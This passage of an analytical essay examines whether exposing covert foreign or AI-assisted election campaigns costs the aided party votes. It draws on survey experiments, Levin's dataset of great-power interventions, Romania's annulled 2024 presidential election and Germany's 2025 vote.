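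Doubt is probably even more useful to a party that benefits from an AI campaign. To blame the party for a network of fake accounts, a voter has to believe that the accounts were fake, that a particular sponsor ran them, and that the party asked the sponsor to. Suppose she is sure the accounts were fake, is 75 percent sure Russia ran them, and thinks that if it did, there is an even chance the party asked it to. For her, the probability that the party asked Russia for help is then 0.75 × 0.5, or about 38 percent. The party can therefore deny asking for help fairly believably, even when there is strong evidence about who ran the accounts.

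Investigators can usually find out more about who ran the accounts than about whether the candidate asked for help, because they can trace payments, logins and reused text, but a request may have been made in a private conversation. An exposed campaign is therefore likely to resemble Tomz and Weeks's 2018 scenario, in which voters learned who interfered, more than their 2023 scenario, in which voters knew for certain that the candidate had asked. This suggests that the losses in the 2023 experiments are closer to a worst case for the beneficiary than to a typical one.

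Exposure can also leave a candidate's role unclear when no foreign power is involved. The New Hampshire robocall was linked to Dean Phillips's consultant, but that didn't show that Phillips had asked for the call. A candidate in that position can blame the consultant.

The 2023 results may also be specific to the United States at that time. Tomz and Weeks note that hearing party leaders argue about Ukraine may have made Americans tolerant of foreign help, and they ask whether voters in less polarized countries would be stricter. They also wonder whether voters would forgive a candidate who asked for foreign help to stop an opponent those voters saw as a threat to democracy. If so, the punishment would be weakest in the elections that voters consider most important.

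### Voters without a party

Some evidence comes from Germany, which has many parties. In *The Impact of Anti-Democratic Foreign Influence on Affective Polarization*, Palchikova and Schulte-Cloos tested what happens when voters learn that a party has links to Russian disinformation. The parties were the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), founded in 2013, and the Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance (BSW), founded in 2024 by the left-wing politician it is named after. Both have opposed German military aid to Ukraine.

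Palchikova and Schulte-Cloos used an online survey experiment to study whether people hold politicians accountable for amplifying foreign disinformation, which requires no request or secret deal. Some participants saw a picture of the network of interactions between one of the parties and Russian disinformation channels on the messaging app Telegram. The party's role here falls somewhere between asking a foreign state for help and receiving it without knowing.

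Participants who learned of the links felt less warmly toward both parties. Most of that drop came from people who don't identify with a party, who should find it easiest to change their minds because they have no loyalty to defend.

Palchikova and Schulte-Cloos also ran a paired conjoint experiment, in which participants choose between two invented candidates whose features, such as party and position on Russia, the researchers vary at random. This lets researchers estimate how much each feature raises or lowers a candidate's chance of being chosen. Non-identifiers penalized candidates from both parties. In the part of the study about the AfD, voters also penalized pro-Russian candidates and preferred those who were tough on Russia.

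If voters care where a candidate stands on a foreign sponsor such as Russia, a candidate who strongly criticizes the sponsor might win some of them back. Palchikova and Schulte-Cloos didn't test whether a party can recover this way after an exposure, and a sudden change of position might look insincere.

Supporters of the BSW did not rally around their party when they learned about its Russian links. Palchikova and Schulte-Cloos argue that people defend a party against such news only when supporting it has become a settled part of who they are, which takes longer than the BSW has existed. They add that the same kind of information can deepen established divisions. The risk raised earlier, that exposure might make supporters angry at the exposer and more loyal to the party, therefore seems smaller for a new party.

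Germans with no party attachment punished a party, but American Independents who read about fake videos did not. This could be because the Germans were responding to a more specific accusation, about a particular party with visible connections, or because the accusation involved Russia. The German experiment included neither AI nor fake videos, so it can't show which of these differences mattered most.

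The drop in warmth may not have lost either party many votes, since plenty of Germans with no party attachment would never have voted for them. The conjoint experiment comes closer to measuring votes, but it also includes people who would reject an AfD candidate whatever they read. Any lost votes would come from people who were considering the party before they saw the picture.

Information about the AfD's links made German participants more committed to liberal democratic norms, while Tomz and Weeks found that foreign interference reduces Americans' faith in democracy. Both can be true, because the Americans read that the favored candidate had won and said whether they trusted the result, whereas the Germans learned about a party's contacts and had no result to distrust. People can believe more firmly in democratic rules after seeing somebody break them and still doubt that the last election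 was fair. Revealing an AI campaign months before a vote may therefore do less harm to trust than revealing it afterwards.

### How loyalty changes the total

The German and American results together suggest that a party's penalty depends heavily on how many of its voters feel attached to it. Suppose that in the invented election, an exposed campaign drives away 1 percent of the party's attached supporters and 10 percent of the unattached ones. These rates are made up, but the gap between them is in line with the German finding.

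| Share of the party's 48,000 supporters who feel attached to it | Attached supporters who leave | Unattached supporters who leave | Total penalty | Net result if 1,000 converts stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 432 | 480 | 912 | +88 |
| 60% | 288 | 1,920 | 2,208 | −1,208 |

When the same campaign is exposed in the same way, the first party gains about as much support as it loses, while the second loses much more than it gains. The second party does worse because more of its voters have no reason to forgive it, although they are no more offended by the campaign.

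This would make exposure more dangerous for new parties and independent candidates, and in countries where fewer people identify with a party. It also supports the earlier guess that AI scandals would hurt most in American primaries and nonpartisan local races. But a party that depends on unattached voters may also gain the most from a hidden campaign, since those voters are probably easier to persuade. If exposure and persuasion both work best on the same people, the table should also show more converts for the second party.

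The 10 percent rate would change with the sponsor's identity. It could be higher if the sponsor were Russia or China and the party had promised that country something. It would probably be lower if the sponsor were a friendly government or a domestic donor, and the second party might then still gain votes overall. At 3 percent, for example, its penalty would be 288 + 576 = 864 votes, leaving a net gain of 136.

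## What foreign interventions have done to election results

Participants in the experiments on foreign help read about it and reported their reactions a few minutes later. In a real election, a foreign power's help can win votes while news of that help loses them, and the result reflects both. The main evidence on the net effect comes from Dov Levin, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong. In elections between 1946 and 2000, the side that a great power helped gained about 3 percentage points on average, and it seems to have gained more when voters knew about the help. This is only weak evidence that a party would be safe if journalists exposed a hidden campaign on its behalf, because sponsors mostly help openly where they expect voters to welcome it.

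### What counts as an intervention

*Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers* (Levin, 2016) lists the known cases from 1946 to 2000 in which the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) tried to decide another country's election. A case counts only if the government acted on purpose to help or hurt one side, and gave up or risked something significant to do it, such as money or the credibility it would lose if a public threat failed.

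Paying for a party's campaign, training only one party's canvassers, spreading scandal about a candidate, and threatening to cut off aid all count as interventions. Neutral election monitoring doesn't, and neither does praising a candidate without a concrete threat or promise. The endorsement that 40 percent of Americans disapproved of in Tomz and Weeks's 2018 survey would therefore not count.

The dataset contains 117 interventions, 81 by the United States and 36 by the Soviet Union or Russia, in 60 countries. Levin compares them with 938 competitive elections for national leadership, meaning elections with several parties or candidates in which the winner got less than 75 percent of the vote. The two powers intervened in about one in nine of these. They backed opposite sides in the same election only seven times, although officials often justified their interference by pointing to the other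 power's.

About 64 percent of the interventions (75) were covert. Levin calls an intervention covert if the average voter didn't know about the help before election day or didn't know that it was related to the election, and overt if voters knew about at least some of the important help and its purpose. Levin judged what voters knew mainly from press coverage at the time.

Levin argues that great powers rarely intervene unless a significant party or politician in the country agrees to cooperate, because the sponsor needs someone who knows the voters. The Ralph Bunche Institute's podcast page *Inside Jobs* uses that phrase because most of these operations rely on local elites. The typical beneficiary in the data has therefore agreed to the help. Voters who found out would be judging someone more like the candidate who asked for foreign help in Tomz and Weeks's 2023 experiments than a candidate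 who had no part in it.

### How Levin found the secret cases

To identify American interventions, Levin started with two lists, one by a critic of US foreign policy and one by a former CIA agent. Neither was fully reliable, so Levin checked each case against congressional investigations, declassified documents, histories and memoirs, and searched similar sources for cases the lists had missed.

The main source for Soviet interventions was the Mitrokhin Archive. Vasili Mitrokhin, a disgruntled KGB archivist, spent 12 years summarizing the agency's files and smuggled his notes to the West after the Cold War. Levin searched the archives of *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Guardian* for overt cases.

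False accusations of foreign meddling were common during the Cold War, so Levin accepted a covert case only with strong evidence. That evidence could be an official admission, government documents or research based on them, testimony from an official who took part in or witnessed the meddling, or a report by a journalist with very good government sources. For Thailand's 1969 election, records show that a US government committee approved millions of dollars in secret funding for a Thai party to improve its chances.

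### Estimating the result without the help

Nobody can observe how an election would have gone without an intervention, so *When the Great Power Gets a Vote* (Levin, 2016) estimates it with an existing model that political scientists use to predict the governing party's share of the vote. The model accounts for the party's previous result, economic growth, average income, trade, the number of competing parties, the region, and whether a president is running for reelection.

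Levin then added a variable that equals 1 if a foreign power helped the incumbent, −1 if it helped a challenger, and 0 if it stayed out. The model's estimate for this variable is the average number of points by which the aided side did better than the other circumstances would predict. For example, if an incumbent's record and economy point to 40 percent of the vote, and incumbents in that position usually get 43 percent when a great power helps them, the help is worth 3 points.

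Using complete data for 698 elections in 121 countries, Levin estimates that a foreign intervention in an incumbent's favor raises the incumbent's vote share by 3.2 points. In the same kind of model, an extra percentage point of economic growth adds about 0.4 points, so the intervention has the same effect as about 8 points of growth. Levin calculates that a shift of this size from the winner to the loser would have changed the outcome of 7 of the 14 US presidential elections from 1960 to 2012, if it had also happened in the decisive states.

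Levin's dissertation, *'George Washington Must Go'* (2014), also separates help with campaigning, such as money or smears against an opponent, from help that changes the conditions of the election, such as foreign aid or threats. The table includes both comparisons, and its ranges are 95 percent margins of error calculated from Levin's standard errors.

| Kind of help | Average gain for the aided side, in points | Range consistent with the data |
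|---|---|---|
| All interventions | 3.2 | 0.8 to 5.6 |
| Overt | 5.4 | 1.0 to 9.9 |
| Covert | 2.3 | −0.5 to 5.0 |
| Covert, leaving out campaigns exposed before the vote | 2.0 | −0.6 to 4.6 |
| Help with campaigning | 2.2 | −0.7 to 5.1 |
| Help that changes conditions | 4.0 | −0.3 to 8.2 |

The estimate for overt help is closer to a test of backfire than the experiments on foreign help could be. Voters in these elections were exposed to the help and knew its source, like group C in the four-group experiment, who saw both the message and the revelation. Levin compares them with voters in elections without foreign help, who resemble group A. On average the aided side did better, so open foreign help didn't usually backfire.

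The evidence that overt help works better than covert help is weaker. The two estimates differ by 3.2 points, but if they are roughly independent, the margin of error on that difference is about ±5.3 points, so chance could easily explain it. Covert help probably works too, since its effect is statistically significant in some versions of Levin's analysis, though not in the main one.

Ten interventions combined open and secret help, and on average the aided side did worse than expected, although this could be due to chance. Levin suspects that only politicians in deep trouble needed both kinds of help. When the United States intervened to help Boris Yeltsin win Russia's 1996 presidential election, polls had put him at 8 percent.

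### Elections where help backfired

Foreign help seems to hurt the aided side in a founding election, which Levin defines as one in a country that has held no competitive national election in the previous six years. About a fifth of the interventions took place in such elections. On average, the aided side did 6.7 points worse in founding elections and 3.2 points better in later ones. This 9.9-point difference has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

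Argentina's 1946 presidential election is one of Levin's main examples. Shortly before the vote, the US State Department published the "Blue Book", which accused Argentina's military government of collaborating with Nazi Germany. Its main target was Juan Perón, a leading member of that government who was running for president. Perón won with 53.7 percent, and Levin estimates that without the American intervention he would have got 47.2 percent and narrowly lost. Perón's party also seems to have thought the intervention helped him. In 1973 it tried to campaign against American interference again, reusing some of the 1946 posters, but the United States did not intervene in that election.

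The Blue Book was also a kind of exposure, since it told voters about a politician's alleged links with a foreign power. But another foreign power with an obvious interest in the result published it, and some Argentines may have resented that more than the links. This is only one case, while the 6.5-point estimate averages many elections, but the case fits the idea that voters can turn against whoever does the exposing.

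Levin's explanation is that parties with little experience of elections don't know their voters well enough to tell a sponsor what would help. Another possibility is that voters in a new democracy have few settled party loyalties, which would make them quicker to punish a party for foreign help, as Germans with no party attachment were in Palchikova and Schulte-Cloos's experiment. Both explanations could be right. The estimate also combines overt and covert help, and voters can't resent help they never hear about, so some of the harm may have come from bad advice or wasted money instead of a backlash.

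### Why open help says little about exposure

In Levin's figures, open help works at least as well as secret help, but sponsors don't choose between the two at random. This is one reason the figures don't show that exposure is harmless to a hidden campaign.

Suppose a great power considers helping one party in each of ten countries. Secret help would gain each party 2 points. Open help would gain 6 points in the five countries where voters like the great power, and lose 4 points in the five where they resent it. The parties know how their voters feel and advise the great power accordingly, so it helps openly in the friendly countries and secretly in the others. A researcher who compared the results would find that open help gained 6 points and secret help gained 2. But if a newspaper revealed the five secret campaigns, and voters reacted as they would to open help, each of those parties would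 end up 4 points worse off than with no help.

In Levin's theory, sponsors tend to help openly when they expect little backlash and secretly when they expect more, and historical documents include examples. The Thai party that received American money in 1969 insisted on secrecy because "A leak would destroy them." In West Germany in 1953, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer pushed the United States for open support, although some American officials feared a backlash. The campaigns that sponsors made public were therefore the ones voters were least likely to punish, while others were often kept secret because someone close to the voters expected a backlash. This is partly why Levin expects overt help to do better.

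A foreign government that openly helps a candidate can also offer voters a benefit if that candidate wins. A few days before Yugoslavia's 2000 election, the United States publicly promised to lift its sanctions if President Slobodan Milosevic lost power, as Levin recounts in *Does foreign meddling in elections matter?* (Oxford University Press). A Yugoslav voter could resent the pressure and still vote for the challenger, Vojislav Kostunica, to end the sanctions. The *Inside Jobs* page mentions a threat to withhold a $20 billion American aid package around a recent vote in Argentina, which gave voters there a similar incentive.

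An exposed campaign of fake accounts doesn't change voters' circumstances, so it belongs with help for campaigning. Such help gained the aided side an estimated 2.2 points, compared with 4.0 for help that did change voters' circumstances, though again the difference could be chance. The most similar interventions are what Levin calls dirty tricks, such as forging documents that accuse a candidate of misconduct. The dissertation found only 14 known cases, too few to estimate their effect separately.

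Levin also thinks covert help is weaker because sponsors have to keep it small enough to deny. AI could ease that limit, since a sponsor can run many more fake accounts or conversations without hiring more people who might reveal the operation. But, as with the eight-week chatbot, more activity would also make the campaign easier to notice.

### Covert campaigns that came out before the vote

The historical cases most relevant to exposure are covert interventions that became public before the vote. Levin counted them as covert in the main analysis, then removed them to check whether they had distorted the result. Levin says only that there were few, but removing them cuts the number of elections from 698 to 695, so there seem to have been three.

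Without these three elections, the estimated gain from covert help falls from 2.3 points to 2.0. If exposure had usually hurt the aided party badly, removing these elections should have raised the estimate. The parties helped in them did, if anything, slightly better than other recipients of covert help. However, three elections can't rule out a large penalty, or show whether the parties would have done even better if nobody had found out.

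The data include about 75 covert interventions, of which roughly 4 percent were exposed early enough to affect the election. If secret help gains a party 2.3 points and exposure would turn this into a loss of 10, a sponsor facing a 4 percent risk of exposure can still expect a gain of 0.96 × 2.3 − 0.04 × 10 = 1.8 points. On these figures, even a severe backlash would have been a weak deterrent, because exposure before election day was so unlikely. The risk is probably higher now that social media platforms, AI companies and researchers look for fake accounts. At a risk of 30 percent, the same sponsor would expect a loss of about 1.4 points.

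Levin could count only the covert campaigns that have since come to light, usually years too late to affect the election. The models don't measure whether a party suffered in later elections after its secret help was exposed. Levin does list longer-term resentment among voters as one reason why politicians who expect to win refuse foreign help.

Levin's book *Meddling in the ballot box* (2020) adds a preliminary analysis of Russia's covert campaign in the 2016 American election. American intelligence agencies partly exposed the campaign a month before election day, when they publicly blamed Russia for hacked Democratic emails. Donald Trump, whom the campaign was meant to help, still won. His win shows that exposure doesn't guarantee defeat, but it doesn't show how many votes he lost because of it.

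### Israel in 1992

A single election can show more about how voters responded than an average over hundreds. In 1992, the United States openly refused to guarantee $10 billion in loans to Israel unless it stopped building settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir of the right-wing Likud party refused to stop despite this pressure.

Likud won 24.9 percent of the vote, and Levin estimates that it would have won 30.3 percent without the American intervention. The difference amounts to five or six of the 120 seats in Israel's parliament. The left-wing opposition parties won a majority of one seat, so the intervention may well have decided who became prime minister.

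But the gap between 24.9 and 30.3 is 5.4 points, exactly Levin's average for overt interventions. Levin got the Israeli figure by running the model with and without the intervention, so the figure depends on the assumption that Israelis responded like voters everywhere else and isn't evidence that they did.

Levin's book uses election surveys from Israel in 1992 and West Germany in 1953 to examine directly how foreign interventions affect elections, according to Lemke's *Review*. In the Israeli case, Levin modeled whether each respondent voted for the left-wing or right-wing bloc.

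Data like these let a researcher compare voters who have similar incomes, religious beliefs and political views but differ in how much they cared about the dispute with Washington. If those who cared more were more likely to vote for the left, the pressure probably worked as intended, but if they were more likely to vote for Shamir, it probably caused a backlash. Levin concludes that the single-election studies and the statistics both support the view that foreign help usually benefits the side that receives it.

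Unlike an experiment, a survey like this can't easily separate voters whom the dispute swayed from those who had already decided. An Israeli who had wanted Shamir out for years could also say that relations with the United States mattered a great deal, even if the loans had not affected their vote. Interviewing the same people before and after the dispute started would mostly solve this problem. The same method would work for an exposed AI campaign if researchers were already surveying a group of voters when the story broke and could interview them again afterward.

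### Objections to Levin's figures

The most obvious objection is that great powers may prefer to back likely winners, who would have done well without them. Levin replies that politicians who expect to win tend to refuse foreign help because it brings obligations and may annoy voters. In Venezuela's 1958 election, one of the main candidates turned down an American offer because he was confident of winning. Great powers also don't want to waste money on a candidate who has no real chance, or to antagonize the eventual winner, so most interventions should happen in close races.

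Levin also tested the objection by matching, which compares elections with an intervention only to similar elections without one, for example those with similar economic growth. This cut the sample to 139 elections, and the estimated effect rose slightly, to 3.5 points. But matching can only account for what researchers can measure, and the sponsor may have had private polls. Levin also acknowledges that matching doesn't change how sponsors choose where and how to intervene. The matched comparison of overt and covert help therefore still compares campaigns that sponsors had good reasons to make public or keep secret.

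Some covert interventions have probably stayed secret, so Levin's data wrongly count those elections as free of interference. If the secret help worked, the true effect would be larger than Levin's estimate, because some of the elections used for comparison were also influenced. If the undiscovered campaigns mostly failed, the estimated average effect of covert help would be too high. Levin thinks they probably didn't mostly fail, because many of the sources on covert campaigns were outside the sponsors' control. For example, Mitrokhin's notes contained evidence of a failed Soviet campaign in India in 1977, and a Senate investigation uncovered a failed American one in Iran in 1980.

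Levin also re-estimated the models about 60,000 times, leaving out every possible combination of up to 5 percent of the known covert cases, and the results hardly changed. This is a limited check, since 5 percent of the 75 cases is three or four.

The dataset also covers only two sponsors, which Levin chose because their secret archives are unusually accessible. Other countries interfere too, as Venezuela under Hugo Chávez did in Peru and Nicaragua after 2000. If only another country interfered in an election between 1946 and 2000, Levin counts that election as free of interference. Bubeck and Marinov (2019), in *Actors, Policies, Strategies*, avoid part of this problem by starting from a random sample of about 10 percent of all elections since the Second World War and looking for interference by a wider set of powers and organizations. Using original data, Bubeck, Jäger and colleagues (2020)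 find that states interfere when the main domestic parties disagree about policies that matter to the outside power. Voters are then likely to see a large difference between the candidates, which may make them more willing to forgive foreign help for their own side.

A great power can also offer voters much more than a company or wealthy donor can. Levin's figures for overt help are therefore weak evidence about a domestic sponsor such as Citizens for Sanity, which can't lift sanctions or withhold a loan.

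The original data end in 2000, before social media. *Introducing PEIG 2.0* (Levin, 2025) extends them to 2014 and rechecks the earlier period for missed cases. The number of interventions rises by 37.4 percent, or about 44 cases, while the period covered grows by only 25.5 percent. Interference could have become more frequent after 2000, Levin could have found missed older cases, or both. Levin also repeated one of the main analyses and found that the effects had not changed since the Cold War. The extended data still end well before anyone could use a chatbot to persuade voters.

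### Damage to democracy

Levin also found, in a 2019 article, that covert interventions make a later breakdown of democracy in the target country more likely. In the dataset article, Levin found no sign that great powers interfere more often in fragile democracies than in established ones, a preference that could have produced the same pattern.

Exposure may be part of the explanation, since Tomz and Weeks found that Americans lost faith in democracy when they read about foreign interference. But few of the covert campaigns became public before the vote, and some stayed secret for decades. Voters who didn't know about the interference can't have lost trust because of it, so at least some of the damage probably came from who won or how they governed.

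## What followed exposure in Romania and Germany

Levin's data include only about three covert campaigns exposed before election day, all from before social media. Two recent elections give a better idea of what might follow an exposed AI campaign. In December 2024, Romania's president released intelligence files about a coordinated TikTok campaign for Călin Georgescu, four days before Georgescu's presidential runoff. In February 2025, Germans elected a new parliament after Elon Musk openly backed the far-right AfD and researchers exposed Russian fake accounts and websites. Polls show no clear loss of support for Georgescu or the AfD afterward, though Musk's car company, Tesla, lost thousands of sales in Germany. But Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the election two days after the files came out, so the effect of exposure alone there is unknown.

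### Georgescu's first round and the files

Georgescu, a pro-Russian nationalist without a party, was polling at about 5 percent a week before the first round on November 24, according to *Elections for the chosen few?* (2025), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW. He won 23 percent and finished first of 13 candidates. Elena Lasconi, a center-right critic of the governing parties, came second with 19 percent, 2,740 votes ahead of the prime minister. Georgescu declared no campaign spending, according to DW's *Romania* (2024). His support had started to rise before the vote, reaching 8 and 11 percent in two polls from the final days.

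President Klaus Iohannis released the files on the evening of December 4. In them, the intelligence services described a campaign that used thousands of TikTok accounts to spread content for Georgescu, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. About 800 of the accounts dated from 2016, according to Universul.net's *Poll* (2024), and the services also counted more than 85,000 cyberattacks during the election. They thought the operation's scale suggested a "state actor", which they didn't name, and compared its methods to those Russia had used against Ukraine.

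The Constitutional Court had confirmed the first-round result on Monday, December 2. On Friday, two days before the runoff, it annulled the whole election.

### What part AI played

One of the court's stated reasons was that Georgescu's campaign had used "opaque and election law-violating digital technologies and artificial intelligence", giving him an unfair advantage over the other candidates. The judges also criticized his campaign's hidden funding.

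The best public evidence of AI use came in September 2025, when Romania's prosecutor general's office published a report on a network it linked to Russia. According to the magazine Green European Journal, prosecutors say several advertising companies built the network from fake social media pages, AI-generated content, and copies of the websites of trusted news outlets and public institutions. The network allegedly included more than 2,000 Facebook pages, which first gathered an audience with anti-government material, then switched to promoting Georgescu as the election approached.

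So AI seems to have produced some of the material, but these reports on the campaign give no evidence that chatbots persuaded voters or that AI ran the TikTok accounts. The campaign relied mainly on many coordinated accounts pushing the same videos so that TikTok's algorithm would show them to more people. AI therefore played a supporting role in the online campaign exposed in Romania.

### How far Russia's role is proved

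By April 2025, Romanian authorities had found ties between Georgescu and both domestic far-right circles and a group of mercenaries, but had not credibly linked him to the Kremlin or shown that Russians paid for his campaign. The prosecutors' report of September 2025 strengthened the case that a Russian-linked network had targeted Romania, but didn't show that the network had changed how people voted.

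The criminal cases concern other things. In September 2026 Georgescu, the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 others went on trial for actions against the constitutional order. Prosecutors say the two men discussed turning protests violent after the annulment, according to Mediafax's *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins* (2026). In November prosecutors also charged Georgescu with running a €1.1 million fraud against a businessman, according to Reuters' *Romanian prosecutors indict former presidential frontrunner on fraud charges* (2026). Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian businessman, faces trial on charges of bribing voters. The Ukrainian site BlackSeaNews reported in October 2026 that investigators consider him the main hidden funder and organizer of Georgescu's digital campaign. If the investigators are right, at least one important sponsor was Romanian, whatever role Russia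 played.

Nicușor Dan, who became president in May 2025, has promised a full report on the annulment but had not published it by early December 2026. On November 27 he said that the court had annulled the election over undeclared campaign spending, not Russian influence (Popescu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan*). He then clarified that he meant only the legal grounds and wasn't denying that Russia had tried to manipulate the election (ACTMedia, 2026, *Decision to annul elections was not based directly on Russian interference*). Six days later, he said for the first time that Georgescu himself had connections with Russia and had profited from a Russian disinformation campaign, but he gave no details (Veridica, *Nicuşor Dan spune că are informaţii despre conexiunile lui Călin Georgescu cu Rusia*).

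The public evidence for a Russian-linked campaign is therefore fairly strong, but the claim that Georgescu worked with Russia rests mostly on the president's word. Romanian voters had even less evidence when they first had to decide whether to blame him.

### Whether support fell when the files came out

Several firms polled Romanians on a runoff between Georgescu and Lasconi. The table's last column leaves out people who were undecided or planned to spoil their ballots, which makes the polls easier to compare.

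| Dates of the poll | Pollster | Georgescu | Opponent | Georgescu's share of those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 26–28 | AtlasIntel | 45.3% | Lasconi, 47.5% | 49% |
| November 27–29 | Sociopol | 60% | Lasconi, 40% | 60% |
| December 1 | CURS | 57.8% | Lasconi, 42.2% | 58% |
| December 1–4 | AtlasIntel | 47.0% | Lasconi, 43.8% | 52% |
| December 3–4 | Sociopol | 63% | Lasconi, 37% | 63% |
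| November 28–December 5 | AtlasIntel | 46.4% | Lasconi, 48.6% | 49% |
| December 17–20, after the annulment | IRES | 48% | Lasconi, 29% | 62% |
| January 2025 | Avangarde | 39% | Crin Antonescu, 38% | 51% |

Sociopol's figures for Georgescu are about 15 points higher than AtlasIntel's from the same days. A gap that large between firms would hide almost any effect of the files, so only polls by the same firm are worth comparing.

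AtlasIntel's last poll is weak evidence that the revelations hurt Georgescu, although Universul.net presented it as a sign that they had, with Lasconi ahead for the first time. AtlasIntel started interviewing six days before the files came out and stopped one day after, so most people probably answered without having heard of them. Lasconi had also led by the same 2.2 points in the firm's late November poll, so the two polls show neither a fall nor a rise. Romanians had less than two days to react before the court annulled the election, and no poll in the table was conducted entirely within that time.

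After the annulment, Georgescu's support in first-round polls rose a lot. He had 38 percent in the Avangarde poll in January, as Ernst reports in *Calin Georgescu heads poll for Romanian president*. In mid-February he had 41 percent in a poll commissioned by consultants to Antonescu, the governing coalition's candidate, according to Romania Insider's *Poll confirms Romanian far-right politician Georgescu at over 40%*. Antonescu's side had no obvious reason to overstate Georgescu's support. A Sociopol poll put him at 50 percent, but MNI's *CEE*, a note for financial markets, warned that the television channel behind that poll was known for nationalist leanings.

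OSW concludes that Georgescu's popularity nearly doubled, from 23 percent to between 40 and 45. This comparison probably overstates the effect of the annulment. He won the 23 percent in a race where 12 other candidates split the vote and many people barely knew who he was. Once he had won the first round, voters of other anti-establishment candidates could see he was their best chance. Within days, about half of Romanians preferred him to Lasconi even in AtlasIntel's polls, where he did worst.

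In the Avangarde poll's runoff, Georgescu had 39 percent to Antonescu's 38. That is 51 percent of those who chose a side, about the same as AtlasIntel had found before the files came out. The IRES poll suggests a larger following, but the table has no earlier IRES poll for comparison. The cautious reading is that Georgescu kept the support he had gained by late November and became the first choice of many more people. The polls show no sign of a penalty large enough to outweigh whatever else was helping him.

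### The annulment and the ban

Georgescu's supporters soon had other reasons to be angry besides the TikTok campaign. In an IRES poll at the end of December, 62 percent of Romanians called the annulment a bad decision (Pieńkowski 2025, *Romanian Political Scene Reacts to Annulled, Rescheduled Presidential Election*). Police detained Georgescu on February 26. His team said he had applied to run again that day. Prosecutors charged him with several offenses and restricted his access to social media. On March 9 the electoral bureau refused to register him, and two days later the Constitutional Court upheld the refusal. The bureau relied on the court's December ruling and didn't mention the new charges or any ties to Russia.

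The Romanian case closely fits reactance theory because a court took away voters' choice, first by canceling the vote and then by letting officials remove the leading candidate. OSW describes Georgescu's image as that of a "martyr" persecuted by the elite. The polls didn't measure anger or counter-arguments, though, so reactance is only a plausible explanation.

Who released the files may also have mattered. By February, 91 percent of Romanians distrusted Iohannis, who had released them, according to another IRES poll. Some of that distrust came from the annulment and from his staying in office past the end of his term. But many of Georgescu's voters had chosen him to vote against the governing parties, and they may have taken an accusation from that side as proof that they were right.

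Who told voters may also explain why Romania doesn't match the earlier prediction that exposure would be most dangerous for independent candidates. In the German experiment, academics told voters about the parties' Russian links, whereas many Romanians who supported no party heard about Georgescu from politicians they already disliked.

The authorities also gave them reasons for doubt. The public files contained only hints of Russian involvement, and officials kept the details secret to protect their sources. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said in January that courts shouldn't annul elections on classified intelligence alone. US Vice President J.D. Vance dismissed the evidence in February as the "flimsy suspicions of an intelligence agency". In Tomz and Weeks's experiments, a candidate who had asked for foreign help lost less support when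 party leaders cast doubt on the story, as Vance did in Georgescu's case.

### Simion's rise and defeat

George Simion, leader of the nationalist party AUR, took Georgescu's place in the re-run election. He had come fourth in November 2024 with 14 percent and had then supported Georgescu. In the new first round on May 4, 2025, he won 41 percent. Pieńkowski (2025), in *Anti-Establishment Candidates Dominate First Round of Re-Run Presidential Election in Romania*, writes that Simion promised to give Romanians back the voice he said the governing parties had stolen from them.

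Most of this rise was a transfer of votes from Georgescu. He and Simion together won 36.8 percent in November, and their combined share grew by only about 4 points in the six months that included the files, the annulment and the ban. This comparison is rough, because some of Georgescu's voters probably moved to Victor Ponta, a former prime minister who also campaigned against the establishment and won 13 percent.

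Simion lost the runoff on May 18 to Nicușor Dan, then the mayor of Bucharest, by 46.4 percent to 53.6. His share was close to the 46 or 47 percent that AtlasIntel had found for Georgescu before the annulment. Turnout rose from 53 percent in the first round to 65 percent, possibly because fear of a nationalist president brought out voters who had stayed home. Some of them may have been angry about the TikTok campaign. But Simion was not the candidate it had promoted. His views on Ukraine and the European Union also gave people many other reasons to vote against him, so his defeat doesn't show whether exposure hurt Georgescu.

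The grievance continued after the election. In a later INSCOP survey, 45.7 percent of Romanians thought the May vote had been unfairly organized, as did 89 percent of AUR voters (Dumitrescu, *Survey shows half of Romanians believe presidential elections were unfairly organized*). This matches Tomz and Weeks's imaginary election, where the losing side lost the most trust. In January 2026 Georgescu was the most trusted politician in a CURS poll, with 36 percent, and AUR had about 38 percent in an INSCOP poll on parliamentary voting, about twice its result in December 2024. Tax increases and spending cuts also helped AUR over that period. But the party still uses the annulment. In November 2026 it presented a 432-page report on it, and President Dan replied the next morning (Coșlea 2026, *Replica lui Nicușor Dan la raportul AUR privind anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*).

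### Germany's open and hidden backers

In Germany nobody canceled the vote or banned a candidate, so the case lacks the biggest complication of the Romanian one. The AfD had two kinds of help. The first was Musk's support, which was public and so left nothing to expose. He wrote on his platform X on December 20, 2024, that only the AfD could save Germany. In January he hosted a live conversation on X with the party's co-leader, Alice Weidel, and spoke by video at a campaign rally.

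The other help was covert and came from Russia. In January CeMAS, a German nonprofit that monitors disinformation, documented posts on X from the "Doppelgänger" operation, known for imitating real newspapers' websites. The same month the investigative newsroom Correctiv revealed a network of about 100 fake German-language news sites, some with AI-generated content. Two days before the vote, German security officials said Russia was behind fake videos that appeared to show election workers cheating the AfD. Much of this material attacked the Greens and other mainstream parties, so the AfD was the likely beneficiary, though nobody showed that it had asked for the help.

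The AfD won 20.8 percent of the vote on February 23, 2025. Most polls had it at 17 to 20 percent in the weeks before Musk's post and at 20 to 22 percent in the last weeks of the campaign. If the party lost votes because of the January revelations, the loss was too small to see in these figures.

An effect large enough to matter could still have gone undetected. A poll of 1,500 people has a margin of error of about 2 points for a party at 20 percent, so it could not reliably detect a half-point penalty from exposure or a half-point gain from the fake accounts. Other news could also have hidden an effect. In late January a fatal knife attack in the Bavarian city of Aschaffenburg put immigration at the center of the campaign, and a week later the Christian Democrats passed a motion on migration with the AfD's votes. Both events may have helped the AfD while journalists were exposing the campaigns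 in its favor.

### The customers Tesla lost

Some Germans punished Musk, rather than the party, for his endorsement. *Political Identity and Consumer Behaviour* (2026), a discussion paper from the labor economics network IZA, compares Tesla sales in left-leaning and right-leaning districts before and after the endorsement. Sales in right-leaning districts rose by up to 30 percent relative to left-leaning ones. Tesla lost at least 6,500 sales in the first half of 2025, worth at least €241 million.

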